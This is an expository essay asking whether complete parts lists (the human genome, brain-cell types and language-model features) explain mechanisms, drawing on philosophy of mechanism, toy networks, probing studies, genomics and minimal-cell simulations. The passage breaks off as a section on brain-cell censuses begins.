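# Whether a complete parts list yields mechanistic understanding: genes, brain cells and neural network features

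## What a parts list leaves unsaid about a mechanism

A parts list describes each component of a system but not how the components connect. Biologists have compiled two very large ones, one of the genes in the human genome and one of the cell types in the brain. Neuroscientists tell these cell types apart mostly by the genes each cell switches on. Since 2023, AI researchers have been compiling a list of the features in language models, the systems behind chatbots. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge or a positive tone. Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of them from the language model's internal activity.

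Whether a complete list of this kind would explain how the system works became a pressing question in AI in 2025. That year, according to *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026), Kantamneni and colleagues found that entries in these dictionaries did not consistently beat much simpler tools at detecting concepts inside a model. Judging whether a list falls short, however, first requires a standard for what counts as explaining the system.

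### What philosophers mean by a mechanism

In one of the best-known accounts, *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines a mechanism as entities and activities organized so that they regularly produce some end state from some starting state. Entities are things, such as neurons or receptors, and activities are what they do. At a chemical synapse, for example, one neuron releases transmitter molecules, which diffuse across a narrow gap, bind to receptors on a second neuron and change its voltage.

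A good parts list could include some of this, since a description of the receptor may well mention that it binds transmitter. It would omit the order, rate and duration of the steps, and the fact that the two cells must be close together for diffusion to work. On this account, if the mechanism is drawn as A→B→C, the arrows stand for the activities that explain it, and an arrow whose activity nobody can specify is a gap in the explanation.

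Other philosophers have disputed the details, such as whether a mechanism must work regularly or could run only once, and whether its parts must obey causal laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) quotes half a dozen definitions and reports broad agreement that, at minimum, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organized in a way that makes them responsible for it. Philosophers still disagree about what causation is, and so about what counts as an activity. But a parts list alone doesn't describe a mechanism under any of these definitions, because they all include organization or interaction among the parts.

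Craver points out in *When mechanistic models explain* that a mechanism is always the mechanism of some phenomenon, and that the phenomenon determines which parts belong to it. For example, sodium channels in a neuron's outer membrane belong to the mechanism of the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along the neuron. The membrane around the nucleus does not, though a complete list of the cell's parts would include both. One way to find out whether a part belongs is to intervene on it. Tetrodotoxin, a poison that blocks sodium channels, stops the pulse. Craver adds that even a list of the relevant parts and their activities would not be enough, because it also matters where the channels are concentrated, when they open, how long they stay open and when they shut.

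He also warns about verbs such as "encode", "process" and "represent", which scientists often use to stand in for an activity they have not identified. These verbs do no harm as placeholders, but scientists who forget that they are placeholders have only an illusion of understanding. The label "represents the Golden Gate Bridge" in a feature dictionary contains such a verb. The label may be true, but it leaves open what the model does with the feature.

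Not all science aims to explain mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts taxonomy, the grouping of similar things, as a legitimate pursuit that proceeds without regard to how those things work. A catalogue of parts can therefore be excellent as a catalogue, and the dispute is over whether it also explains how the parts work together.

### When a list of parts is enough

For some properties a parts list really does suffice. The weight of a sandpile follows from the weights of the grains, and nobody needs to know which grain lies where. William Wimsatt, a philosopher of biology, turned this observation into a test. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, treats a property of a whole as a mere sum of its parts only if it meets four conditions, which he spells out again in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems* (2006):

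- Rearranging the parts, or swapping them for equivalent ones, leaves the property as it was.
- Adding or removing parts changes at most the amount of the property, never its kind.
- Taking the system apart and regrouping the pieces makes no difference.
- The parts neither help nor hinder one another in producing the property.

Few properties meet all these conditions. In the 2006 paper, Wimsatt goes through a table of examples and finds only one that does, mass. Even volume fails, because salt and water take up less room together than apart. Haemoglobin fails the last condition, since its four subunits take up and release oxygen more efficiently as a group than they would singly. An electronic oscillator is a more extreme case, because it can be made from a coil, a capacitor, a resistor and a voltage source, none of which oscillates alone. Wimsatt insists that these failures are compatible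 with explaining wholes by their parts. The explanation has to include how the parts are connected.

Wimsatt's most useful example is a chain of ideal amplifiers. The total amplification is the product of the individual ones, whatever their order. Calculating it this way requires knowing that the amplifiers are connected in a chain, which is a fact about wiring as well as parts. If some are connected in parallel, swapping amplifiers can change the total. Order also matters in a chain of real amplifiers, because they distort signals that are too weak or too strong. Wimsatt thinks that most systems that seem to be the sum of their parts depend on a similar assumption about arrangement, so familiar that nobody states it. Anyone who claims that a parts list predicts a system's behaviour should answer this point.

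### Three networks from one parts list

A network small enough to check by hand shows how computation fails Wimsatt's test. An artificial neural network consists of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, the strength of that connection, and adds up the results. It then applies a simple rule to the total to get its output, called its activation. A layer's activations, listed in order, form its activation vector. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Training sets the billions of weights in a language model, but a person can choose the weights in a network this small.

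Let the inputs x1 and x2 each be 0 or 1. There are two hidden units, and a unit "fires" when it outputs 1 instead of 0. Unit h1 fires if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, so it detects that at least one input is on. Unit h2 fires if x1 + x2 ≥ 2, so it detects that both are. A single output unit receives h1 and h2. Now give it three different rules:

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 ≥ 1 (OR) | h1 + h2 ≥ 2 (AND) | h1 − h2 ≥ 1 (XOR) |
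|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first network computes OR (at least one input is on), the second computes AND (both are on), and the third computes XOR (exactly one is on). All three have the same hidden units. The parts list "h1: at least one input on" and "h2: both inputs on" is therefore complete and correct for each network, but it isn't enough to tell which of the three functions a network computes.

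The output unit is also a part, and a correct description of it would settle which function the network computes. But if the description gives the unit's weights and threshold, it includes the strengths of the connections, which a parts list leaves out. If the description is "fires when exactly one input is on", it restates the behaviour that needed explaining.

A wiring diagram would not distinguish the three networks either, because both hidden units connect to the output in each one. The OR and XOR networks differ in the sign of one weight, and the OR and AND networks differ only in the threshold.

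The gap shows up again when someone damages the network. Suppose an experimenter switches off one hidden unit, so that it always outputs 0:

| Original network | With h2 off | With h1 off |
|---|---|---|
| OR | still OR | becomes AND |
| AND | never fires | never fires |
| XOR | becomes OR | never fires |

The same damage to the same well-described part has no effect on one network, silences another and makes the third compute a different function. Rearranging parts also has mixed results. Swapping the two hidden units' connections to the output doesn't change what OR and AND compute, because their output rules only add the units' values. XOR's output rule becomes h2 − h1 ≥ 1, which is never true. OR and AND therefore pass the rearrangement part of Wimsatt's test but fail when parts are removed.

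### Information that a network contains and does not use

There is a second way for a catalogue to mislead, and it concerns how researchers decide what goes into it. The simplest tool for finding out what a layer contains is the linear probe, a name that goes back, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), to work by Alain and Bengio. A probe computes

score = w·a + b

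where a is the activation vector, w is a list of weights with one for each unit, and b is a constant. The product w·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, so that the score comes out above zero when the concept of interest is present and below zero when it is absent.

In the AND network, a probe with w = (1, −1) and b = −½ has the score h1 − h2 − ½, which is positive for exactly the two rows of the table where one input is on. The probe therefore detects XOR without error, even though the network computes AND. To test whether the network uses XOR, we can change the probe's score most directly by adding any amount t to h1 and subtracting t from h2. This leaves the AND output unchanged, because the output depends only on h1 + h2.

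No linear probe could have found XOR in the raw inputs. For the rows with one input on, it would need w1 + b > 0 and w2 + b > 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b > 0. For the other two rows, it would need b ≤ 0 and w1 + w2 + b ≤ 0, which add up to w1 + w2 + 2b ≤ 0, a contradiction. The information was still in the inputs, since they determine the XOR value. The hidden layer put it in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, as a by-product of detecting other things. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* draws the same distinction, noting that a failed linear probe may mean only that the information is there in some other form.

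*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a similar construction, a network that adds three digits. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two digits and another holds the third digit, so probes recover both values perfectly. Neither unit contributes to the answer, because both have output weights of zero. The total comes from another unit that adds all three digits by itself.

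Although these examples were built to make a point, trained networks also contain information they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, mentions leftovers from earlier processing that later layers never access. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on image models trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes can read the count accurately from the image patches that contain objects, but those patches have no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the same patches do influence the answer, but probes on them perform poorly. A catalogue of what probes can detect would therefore include parts that don't affect the answer and miss some that do.

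Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found an especially clear case in Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19" and fitted a probe to predict the person's birth year from the model's activations. Then they tested whether the model uses the direction the probe found. For example, they took a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and replaced the activation's component along that direction with the value from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model relies on that direction, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

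Intervening with an ordinary least-squares probe, which minimizes the error on the examples, did not move the model's output. The mean squared error against the new decade was 13.7, the same as with no intervention, or a typical miss of about 3.7 decades. A ridge probe, which also penalizes large weights, reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction that the researchers trained directly for its effect on the output reduced it to 6.4. Yet the ordinary probe predicted the birth year much more accurately than the other two, at least on the data used to fit it. Its squared error was 0.07, compared with 0.25 for the ridge probe and 0.69 for the direction trained on effects.

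The reason is visible in the formula for the weight that a probe puts on each principal direction of the activations (the uncorrelated directions along which they vary):

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the size of the penalty, which is zero for the ordinary probe. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, the denominator is tiny without the penalty, so even a small accidental correlation with birth year gets a very large weight. The penalty keeps the denominator from getting close to zero.

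The result is less damning for probes than it first looks, because with a suitable penalty they can land near a direction that the model uses. On a toy model in the same paper, the ridge probe did almost exactly as well as the direction trained on effects. But the researchers chose the penalty by intervening and checking the effect on the output. Had they gone by accuracy alone, they would have picked the useless probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a compatible result for dictionary features. Switching off features that mattered to both a probe and the model flipped the model's output far more often than switching off features that mattered only to the probe. Switching off the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour as it was.

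### Four senses of "complete"

People who argue about whether a complete list explains a system often mean different things by "complete". A description could be complete because:

1. it names every part;
2. it describes every part correctly;
3. it gives every connection;
4. it gives every strength and rate, meaning how strongly each part acts on the next, how fast and for how long.

In the small networks above, you can't tell from the names, descriptions and connections whether a network computes OR, AND or XOR. Only the strengths, including thresholds, distinguish them. Rates don't matter in these networks because they have no clock, but they clearly matter at a synapse.

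Naming every part also assumes that everyone agrees on what the parts are. An animal can be divided into organs, cells or molecules, and Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a neural network has one true set of parts either. They would judge each division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. If they are right, a parts list can be complete only at a particular level of detail. Craver remarks that an ideally complete description of a mechanism would contain too much detail for any human being to learn anything from it.

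### What understanding should let someone do

One sign of understanding a system is being able to predict its behaviour in new conditions. This is the weakest sign, since a falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. The four rows of the XOR network's truth table predict its response to every possible input, but they don't show what happens when h2 breaks.

Predicting the effects of interventions takes more than a parts list. Craver, following the philosopher James Woodward, measures the depth of an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would happen if things were different. A review of Craver's book *Explaining the Brain* (2007) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that most explanations in neuroscience are meant to help control the brain in some way.

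Repairing a system or building another also takes more than a parts list. Wimsatt compares biology to reverse engineering and repeats a story from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who spent much of the war as an aeronautical engineer. Maynard Smith examined pieces of crashed German aircraft, trying to work out whether the Germans had put a component in a different place for a reason or by accident. Having the parts did not settle the question. The toy network is easier to modify. Making the weight from h2 negative and lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 turns AND into XOR, but nobody could work that out from the entries for h1 and h2 alone.

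Finally, someone who understands a system can explain why it behaves as it does. The XOR network fires when at least one input is on, except when both are, because h2 then cancels the signal. A model can predict very well without providing this kind of explanation. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential that can be used to derive many electrical properties of many kinds of neuron. They denied that the equations explained why the membrane's conductance changes as it does, and Craver agrees. The explanation came later, as researchers worked out what ion channels are and how they open and close.

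Researchers disagree about whether knowing a system's parts, connections and connection strengths is always enough to explain why it behaves as it does. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports the worry that even for a common circuit board, knowing the parts and their causal arrangement doesn't capture the dynamics of their interaction. Language models are an example of this problem. Their engineers have the exact value of every weight, so at the level of single neurons they know all the parts, connections and strengths. They can also find out what any change would do by making it and running the model. But they mostly cannot explain why the model gave a particular answer. As Williams and colleagues note, single neurons often have no clear role of their own, perhaps because a network spreads each feature across many neurons that also serve other features. Unlike biologists, who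 began with named parts and had to find the connections, AI researchers had the connections from the start and are still looking for parts worth naming.

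## The Human Genome Project: what the sequence gave and what it did not

The list of human genes came from a plan in the mid-1980s to read the whole human genome. DNA is a chain of four chemical units, which biologists write as the letters A, C, G and T, and a human genome contains about three billion of them. A gene is a stretch of DNA that cells copy into RNA, a similar molecule. If the gene is protein-coding, the cell uses the RNA as instructions for building a protein, and proteins carry out most of a cell's functions. With the full sequence, biologists hoped to find every gene and read off any protein it codes for.

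### What supporters promised and critics objected

The Human Genome Project officially began in October 1990, with an estimated cost of $3 billion and a target completion date of 2005. Some supporters expected a great deal from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Human Genome Project*, Daniel Koshland, the editor of *Science*, suggested in 1989 that genes were responsible for poverty and homelessness as well as mental illness, and that sequencing would help the poor. The biologist Leroy Hood expected people to learn more about human development and disease in 25 years than they had in the previous 2,000. Francis Collins, who took over the main US centre in 1993, predicted that by 2010 doctors would routinely send patients' DNA for testing and advise them on their risks of disease.

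Many biologists thought the project was a mistake. They said sequencing was routine work that would take money from smaller and better projects. They also argued that most of the letters would be "junk" DNA that codes for no protein, and that even where the sequence contained a gene, it would not show what the gene does.

Issues in Science and Technology's *Notes from a Revolution* names some of the objectors. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate, estimated that sequencing the genome would take 100 years, which was about right for the technology of 1985. The cancer researcher Robert Weinberg doubted that the data would reveal much, since so little of the genome codes for proteins. The biochemist Martin Rechsteiner wrote to colleagues across the United States calling the project a waste of national resources, and in 1990 he testified against it in the Senate. So did the microbiologist Bernard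 Davis, who argued that researchers working on their own would sequence the genome anyway. Baltimore soon changed his mind and helped win support for the project, but others never did.

Eric Lander had led the group that contributed the largest share of the public human genome sequence. In *The Human Genome Project and Beyond*, a lecture he gave the week the draft sequence came out, he conceded two points to the project's early critics. In 1985, nobody knew how to sequence a human genome or exactly what they would do with the result.

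### The sequence, and fewer genes than expected

Two drafts of the genome came out in February 2001, one from the public project and one from Celera, a company led by J. Craig Venter. The public draft covered about 94 percent of the genome. The public consortium declared the project complete in April 2003, two years early, after US agencies had spent $2.7 billion and the Wellcome Trust in Britain £150 million. Some highly repetitive stretches were still missing because the methods of the time could not assemble them. Nurk and colleagues (2022), in *The complete sequence of a human genome*, closed the remaining gaps using machines that read much longer pieces of DNA. They added almost 200 million letters and roughly 100 predicted protein-coding genes. The cells they sequenced had no Y chromosome, and a complete Y sequence followed in 2023.

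Humans have far fewer genes than most scientists expected. Six months before the draft sequences, most expected about 100,000, and some as many as 140,000, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Scientists ponder sequence of genes* (2001). Lander traced the figure of 100,000 to a rough calculation by the sequencing pioneer Walter Gilbert, which textbooks had repeated. The drafts suggested 30,000 to 40,000, and the estimate has since fallen below 20,000. *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a millimetre-long roundworm whose sequence came out in 1998, has about as many, so the number of protein-coding genes doesn't explain why a person is more complicated than a worm.

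We learn so little from the count partly because a cell can cut and join the RNA copy of a gene in several ways to make different proteins. *The status of the human gene catalogue* (2023) notes that the number of known RNA variants made this way grew dramatically while the number of genes shrank. Researchers have also found many genes whose RNA does not code for protein, and most of these genes have no known function.

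Even the protein-coding list isn't final. Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, merged the three main reference lists and got 21,871 genes. All three lists include 19,268 of these, but the other 2,603, almost one in eight, are missing from at least one list. The researchers think that as many as 3,000 entries may not be protein-coding genes at all. Wrong entries are hard to remove because no experiment can show that a stretch of DNA never codes for a protein.

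Some of the disagreement is about definitions. For example, the three lists treat fragments of antibody genes differently. The number of disputed entries has fallen by about a third since 2018, not counting those fragments or genes whose RNA always extends into a neighbouring gene. Curators are still revising the lists, and GENCODE (2026), which produces one of them, published its fiftieth human release in June 2026.

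Identifying a gene also does not tell biologists what it does. *Too many roads not taken* (Edwards et al., 2011) estimated that about three quarters of protein research still went to the 10% of proteins that biologists knew about before the genome was mapped. *Functional unknomics* (Rocha et al., 2023) selected 260 poorly understood genes that humans share with fruit flies and reduced the activity of each in flies. Reducing the activity of some genes killed the flies, while reducing that of others impaired fertility, movement or resistance to stress. The experiment showed that flies need some of these genes, but finding out how the genes work would take more research.

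### A parts list for an aircraft

People who think the project was oversold often compare the sequence to a list of aircraft parts. Lander himself was making the comparison in 2001, around the time of the draft. He told the Harvard Gazette that a list of 100,000 parts for a Boeing 777 doesn't show how to put the plane together or how it flies. Margaret Lock, an anthropologist, attributes a version about a Boeing 747 to unnamed "knowledgeable commentators". In that version, the owner of the list also knows nothing about aeronautics, which even a perfect assembly diagram would not explain.

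Lander kept using the comparison as the research progressed. He told the journalist James Fallows in *When Will Genomics Cure Cancer?* (2014) that researchers were still laying out the parts on the floor of a hangar, and that younger scientists were now working out the circuits they fit into. He was more optimistic in The Times of Israel's *This man's work will change your life*, where he said the wiring diagram would take researchers 80 percent of the way to solving the plane's problems. That estimate seems high, since a wiring diagram was not enough to tell even the OR, AND and XOR networks apart.

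### Predicting height without explaining it

The sequence was most useful for diseases that a single faulty gene can cause. In the twenty years after the draft, the number of such diseases with a known genetic basis rose from 1,257 to 4,377, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Knowing the gene speeds up diagnosis, but treatment is harder. A 2017 list has only 59 genes that carry a high risk of disease and have an established medical response.

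Most common diseases, and traits such as height, depend on many genes and on the environment. To study them, researchers use genome-wide association studies. They start with places in the genome where people differ by a letter, which are known as variants. Everyone has two copies of most chromosomes, so a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. For each variant in turn, the researchers fit a line to the data:

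height = constant + β × number of copies

Here β is the average difference in height that goes with one extra copy. Since a study tests around a million variants, some will appear to be associated with height by chance. Researchers therefore usually accept an association only if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than five times in 100 million.

An association between a genetic variant and a trait is only a clue to the cause. People inherit DNA in long blocks, so a variant with no effect may be associated with a trait because it is usually inherited with a variant that does affect it. Most associated variants lie outside protein-coding sequence, often in stretches that affect how much RNA a cell makes from some gene, and it may not be obvious which gene.

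To predict a person's height, researchers add up the effects into a polygenic score:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where x₁ is the person's number of copies of the first variant, and so on for all m variants. Suppose there were only three, with effects of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 centimetres, and someone had two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third. The score would be 0.6 − 0.2 + 0 = 0.4, so we would expect this person to be 0.4 centimetres taller than someone with no copies of any of them. In form this is the same kind of weighted sum as a linear probe.

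This has worked best for height. Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, combined data from 5.4 million people and found 12,111 variants independently associated with height. These variants accounted for about 40 percent of the variance in height among people of European ancestry who were not in the study. Adult heights within one sex have a standard deviation of around 6.5 centimetres, so predictions from these variants are still typically off by about 5 centimetres. The average height of a person's parents predicts their height about as well, without any genetic data.

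The large number of associations makes explanation harder. The 12,111 variants cluster in segments that make up about a fifth of the genome. They are denser near genes already known to cause disorders of bone growth, which is a hint about mechanism. But a β of a tenth of a centimetre doesn't identify which cells the variant affects, at what age, or through which proteins, so someone could know every term in the score without knowing how bones grow.

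The score also does worse in people of non-European ancestry, who made up a minority of the sample. The same variants accounted for only about 10 to 20 percent of the variance among them. One reason is that neighbouring variants are inherited together in different combinations in different populations, so a variant that closely tracks the causal one in Europeans may track it poorly elsewhere. Variant frequencies also differ between populations. If the score had identified the causal variants, it would depend less on which other variants are inherited with them.

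The score predicts height well by treating it as a plain sum, the one case in which a parts list is enough by Wimsatt's test. This may be some evidence that the connections between parts matter less than the critics think. The evidence is limited because the sum is over small differences between people whose bodies all work, and each β is averaged over the genes and upbringing of the people in the study. Small changes to a complicated system often add up nearly in proportion, just as a short piece of a curve looks straight. The score's accuracy is therefore little guide to what would happen if someone deleted the genes involved, and one has to delete them to find out.

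For most diseases, the variants found in the first association studies accounted for a small part of what twin and family studies had attributed to inheritance, a gap that geneticists called "missing heritability". For height, larger studies have closed most of the gap that common variants were expected to explain, but they have not shown how those variants affect height.

### Why small effects are everywhere

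*An Expanded View of Complex Traits* (Boyle, Li and Pritchard, 2017) proposed the omnigenic model, which could explain why a fifth of the genome is associated with height. In this model, a trait has some core genes, whose products affect it directly. Thousands of other genes are also active in a cell type relevant to the trait, and their products regulate one another in a densely connected network. A variant that changes the output of one of these peripheral genes slightly changes the output of its neighbours, and eventually that of some core genes. Each effect is tiny, but there are so many peripheral genes that together they account for most of the heritability.

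Boyle and colleagues estimated that more than 100,000 variants independently affect height. If the model is right, collecting more associations would eventually produce a list of nearly every gene active in the relevant cells, and a gene's presence on that list would be almost uninformative. Researchers would need to know where each gene sits in the network and how strongly it acts on the core genes.

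Wray and colleagues (2018) questioned the division into core and peripheral genes in *Common Disease Is More Complex Than Implied by the Core Gene Omnigenic Model*. They argued that many diseases may have no well-defined core, since different combinations of genes and tissues can lead to the same diagnosis. They did not dispute that very many variants have small effects. Data from association studies are consistent with both views, and only experiments on what the genes do can decide between them.

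### The smallest genome that works

It is hard to test in human cells whether a parts list is enough to explain how a cell works, because so much about them is unknown. A bacterium that researchers have stripped of every gene it can live without is a better test, because if a complete list of genes can explain any cell, it should explain this one.

In 2016 Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues reported JCVI-syn3.0, a cell with a minimal genome, in *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*. They started from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium with about 900 genes, and wanted a cell so simple that they could work out what every gene did. *Mycoplasma* species were already known to live with few genes. Two other bacteria had 256 genes in common, which some biologists had proposed as the minimal set for life.

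The researchers first tried to design the genome from what molecular biologists already knew and some data on which genes the cell can survive without. They kept 432 protein genes and 39 RNA genes. To find mistakes, they divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell whose other seven segments came from the full genome. Only one of the eight produced living colonies, and those grew poorly.

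The researchers inserted foreign DNA at random places in the full genome, breaking one gene in each cell. They then let the cells grow for more than 40 generations and checked which insertions remained. A gene was essential if no insertion in it survived. If insertions appeared at first but disappeared as the cells multiplied, the cell could live without the gene but grew slowly. These "quasi-essential" genes were the main thing missing from the first design. In the initial count, 240 genes were essential, 229 quasi-essential and 432 neither.

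Deleting genes one at a time still isn't enough to determine what a minimal genome contains, because two genes may do the same essential job. A cell can survive losing either one, so both look dispensable, but it dies if it loses both. A list that marks each gene as essential or not can't show this either, so the researchers had to build genomes and test whether cells could live with them.

After three more rounds of designing, building and testing, they had a cell with 473 genes. The cell doubles about every three hours, and its genome is smaller than that of any independently growing cell found in nature. They did not know the biological function of 149 of the genes, almost a third. In GeekWire's *Syn 3.0 minimal genome cells*, Venter, one of the researchers, concluded that it was far too early to talk about editing the human genome.

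The number of genes with unknown functions has fallen since. Most later work has used syn3A, a sturdier relative with 493 genes, of which 452 code for proteins. *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell* (2019) put 91 of these in the "unclear" class, and a 2022 paper gives 87, about a fifth. *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019) counts 30 essential genes whose function is unclear.

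That paper also shows how much a map of connections can help with prediction. It presents a nearly complete map of the cell's metabolism, the chemical reactions that turn nutrients into energy and building material. It uses the map to predict which genes the cell needs, with a method that requires little information about how fast each reaction runs, and compares the predictions with experiments in which insertions had broken the genes. On a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the agreement was 0.59. The wiring diagram was therefore useful for predicting the effects of interventions, though it still got a good number of genes wrong.

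### What a simulated cell needs besides its genes

To predict what the cell does over time, researchers need much more. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built a simulation of syn3A, and the things they had to add make a good inventory of what the gene list leaves out:

1. They needed the reactions. Their metabolic model started from 175 reactions involving the products of 155 genes. About 2,000 more covered copying DNA, making RNA and protein, and breaking RNA down.
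2. Each reaction needed a rate. Most of the rates came from measurements in related organisms, because nobody had made them in syn3A.
3. They needed starting amounts. Researchers had counted most of the proteins in syn3A itself, but the concentrations of small molecules came mainly from *Escherichia coli*, a much larger bacterium, with adjustments.
4. They needed the geometry. Electron-microscope images of a frozen cell gave its outline and the positions of 503 ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. A program then threaded the DNA between the ribosomes and scattered most of the other molecules at random.
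5. They needed the surroundings, meaning the nutrients in the liquid around the cell, which limit what it can take in.

The researchers ran two versions of the simulation. The spatial version tracked where large molecules were and let them react only when they met, but it required so much computation that it covered only the first 20 minutes of life for eight cells. The simpler version treated the cell as a well-stirred liquid and covered a whole growth cycle for 207 cells. Both versions used deterministic equations for metabolism but treated events such as copying a gene as random, because a cell may hold only a few copies of a given RNA.

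Several of the simulation's results were roughly right. The surface area of the simulated cells doubled in 97 minutes on average, while real cells double in about 105. RNA molecules lasted about two minutes in the spatial version, as they do in a related bacterium. Most proteins roughly doubled in number over the cycle, as they must for the daughter cells to resemble the mother. These results followed from the reactions, rates and amounts together and were not entered directly.

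One result shows what reaction rates add. Syn3A uses one molecule of a substance called PEP to bring in one molecule of glucose, and breaking down that glucose yields two molecules of PEP. Reactions that make energy carriers and the building blocks of DNA and RNA also use PEP. If they take more than half, the cell brings in less glucose and so makes even less PEP, until it can't feed itself. This happened to 33 of the 207 simulated cells. All 207 had the same genes and wiring diagram, so neither can be used to predict which cells will starve. In the simulation, the starving cells recovered when the researchers put back a gene that lets the cell process glucose without using PEP. This is a prediction about an intervention that nobody had tried on living bacteria when the study was published.

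The simulation also relied on many assumptions. When the metabolic map required a reaction that no known gene could account for, the researchers assumed that one of the uncharacterized proteins performed it. They raised the amount of one enzyme from a measured 227 molecules to 775, in line with *E. coli*, because the low count did not fit the known chemistry. They left out several known regulators and the machinery that pinches the cell in two. The well-stirred version could produce at most two copies of the site where DNA copying starts for each copy of the site where it ends, while real cells averaged more than three.

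A newer simulation, described by Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, does better. It followed the cell in space and time through a complete cycle, including division, and matched the measured ratio. Simulating one 105-minute cycle takes six days of computing. Yates (2026) reports in *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* that, in repeated runs, the simulated cycle was on average within two minutes of the real one.

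The two-minute figure is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the team used images of growing cells to constrain how the simulated ones grow and refined the simulation against experiments as they went. The simulation also doesn't model every atom. According to the newsletter Plenty of Room's *Have you ever wanted to simulate a whole cell*, the researchers had to add a small force to pull the two chromosomes apart, and they left out the clusters in which several ribosomes read one RNA molecule, so the simulated cells made less protein than they should. A 2026 follow-up, *Chromosome segregation in a minimal bacterial cell driven by SMC protein complexes*, looks more closely at how a group of proteins separates the chromosomes.

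The simulation does well even though dozens of genes in syn3A have no clear function, which is odd if explanation has to start with a complete list. The simulated cells make and carry the proteins these genes encode, but most of those proteins have no role in the model. Their functions may matter little for the timing of the cycle, or the measured amounts and borrowed rates may already include their effects. We can't determine which from the simulation. But for this phenomenon, a partial list with rates and amounts was far more useful than a complete list could have been without them.

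### The infrastructure defence

Defenders of the genome project answer nearly all the criticisms above by saying that the sequence was never meant to explain cells. Norton Zinder, who chaired the project's advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health, said early on that the project was creating an infrastructure for science, not doing the science itself. Lander made the same case in 2001, saying that the project would supply tools that a single smart graduate student could use in her own experiments.

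The Human Genome Project did very well as infrastructure. Association studies rely on a reference sequence to locate each variant and identify nearby genes. The first such study appeared in 2005, and by 2018 there were more than 5,000. Lander told Fallows that in about five years researchers had gone from knowing of no genes behind schizophrenia to roughly 100, and that most of the 800 cancer drugs then in development targeted particular gene products. The cost of sequencing had fallen about a million-fold in twelve years.

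The best example may be a treatment for sickle-cell disease, in which a faulty form of haemoglobin deforms red blood cells. Before birth, people make a different form, fetal haemoglobin, and patients who keep making some of it have milder symptoms. Association studies in 2007 and 2008 compared adults with more and less fetal haemoglobin and linked the difference to a gene called *BCL11A*, but did not show what the gene did. When researchers reduced its activity in developing red blood cells, fetal haemoglobin rose, which showed that *BCL11A* normally holds it down. They later found that the associated variants lie in a stretch of DNA that boosts the gene specifically in these cells. The therapy Casgevy uses CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen sequence, to disable that stretch in a patient's own stem cells. British and American regulators approved it in late 2023.

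Researchers needed the reference sequence at almost every step, including to check that the cut would not also land elsewhere in the genome. The cut's location also counters Weinberg's complaint, because it is in DNA that codes for no protein, and sequencing only the protein-coding parts would have missed it. But researchers learned what *BCL11A* does by intervening, not from the sequence.

The defence is strong, but it concedes one of the critics' points. Issues in Science and Technology calls the original objections "seriously misguided", which looks right for the objections about money and usefulness. The objection that sequence does not give function has held up much better. In 2010 doctors were not routinely ordering genome tests, as Collins had envisaged they would be, and around the tenth anniversary of the project's completion scientists agreed that the promised revolution in medicine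 had not yet arrived.

It's harder to say how much credit the project itself deserves. These methods could not exist without a sequence, but Davis had argued that biologists would produce one without a special programme. Celera's attempt suggests that somebody would have tried, though it relied heavily on the public data and planned to sell access. The public groups had agreed to release their data every 24 hours with no restrictions, so a graduate student with no budget could use the result. Without the project, this free access would probably have been the hardest part of the infrastructure to get.

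Biologists soon used the reference genome to make another catalogue, this one of brain cells. Single-cell sequencing captures the RNA in one cell at a time, reads it in short pieces and matches each piece to the genome to identify the gene it came from. The matches show which genes the cell has switched on. After doing this for millions of brain cells, researchers could begin to sort them into types.

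## The census of brain cells and the charge of stamp collecting

Long before anyone could sequence the RNA in a single cell, neuroscientists sorted neurons into types by their shape and by where the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output, ended. They also recorded how each neuron fired when they injected current, and stained it to find out which transmitter it released. They had to do this one neuron at a time, and even a mouse has tens of millions of neurons. A cell census instead uses single-cell sequencing, which machines can do for millions of cells.

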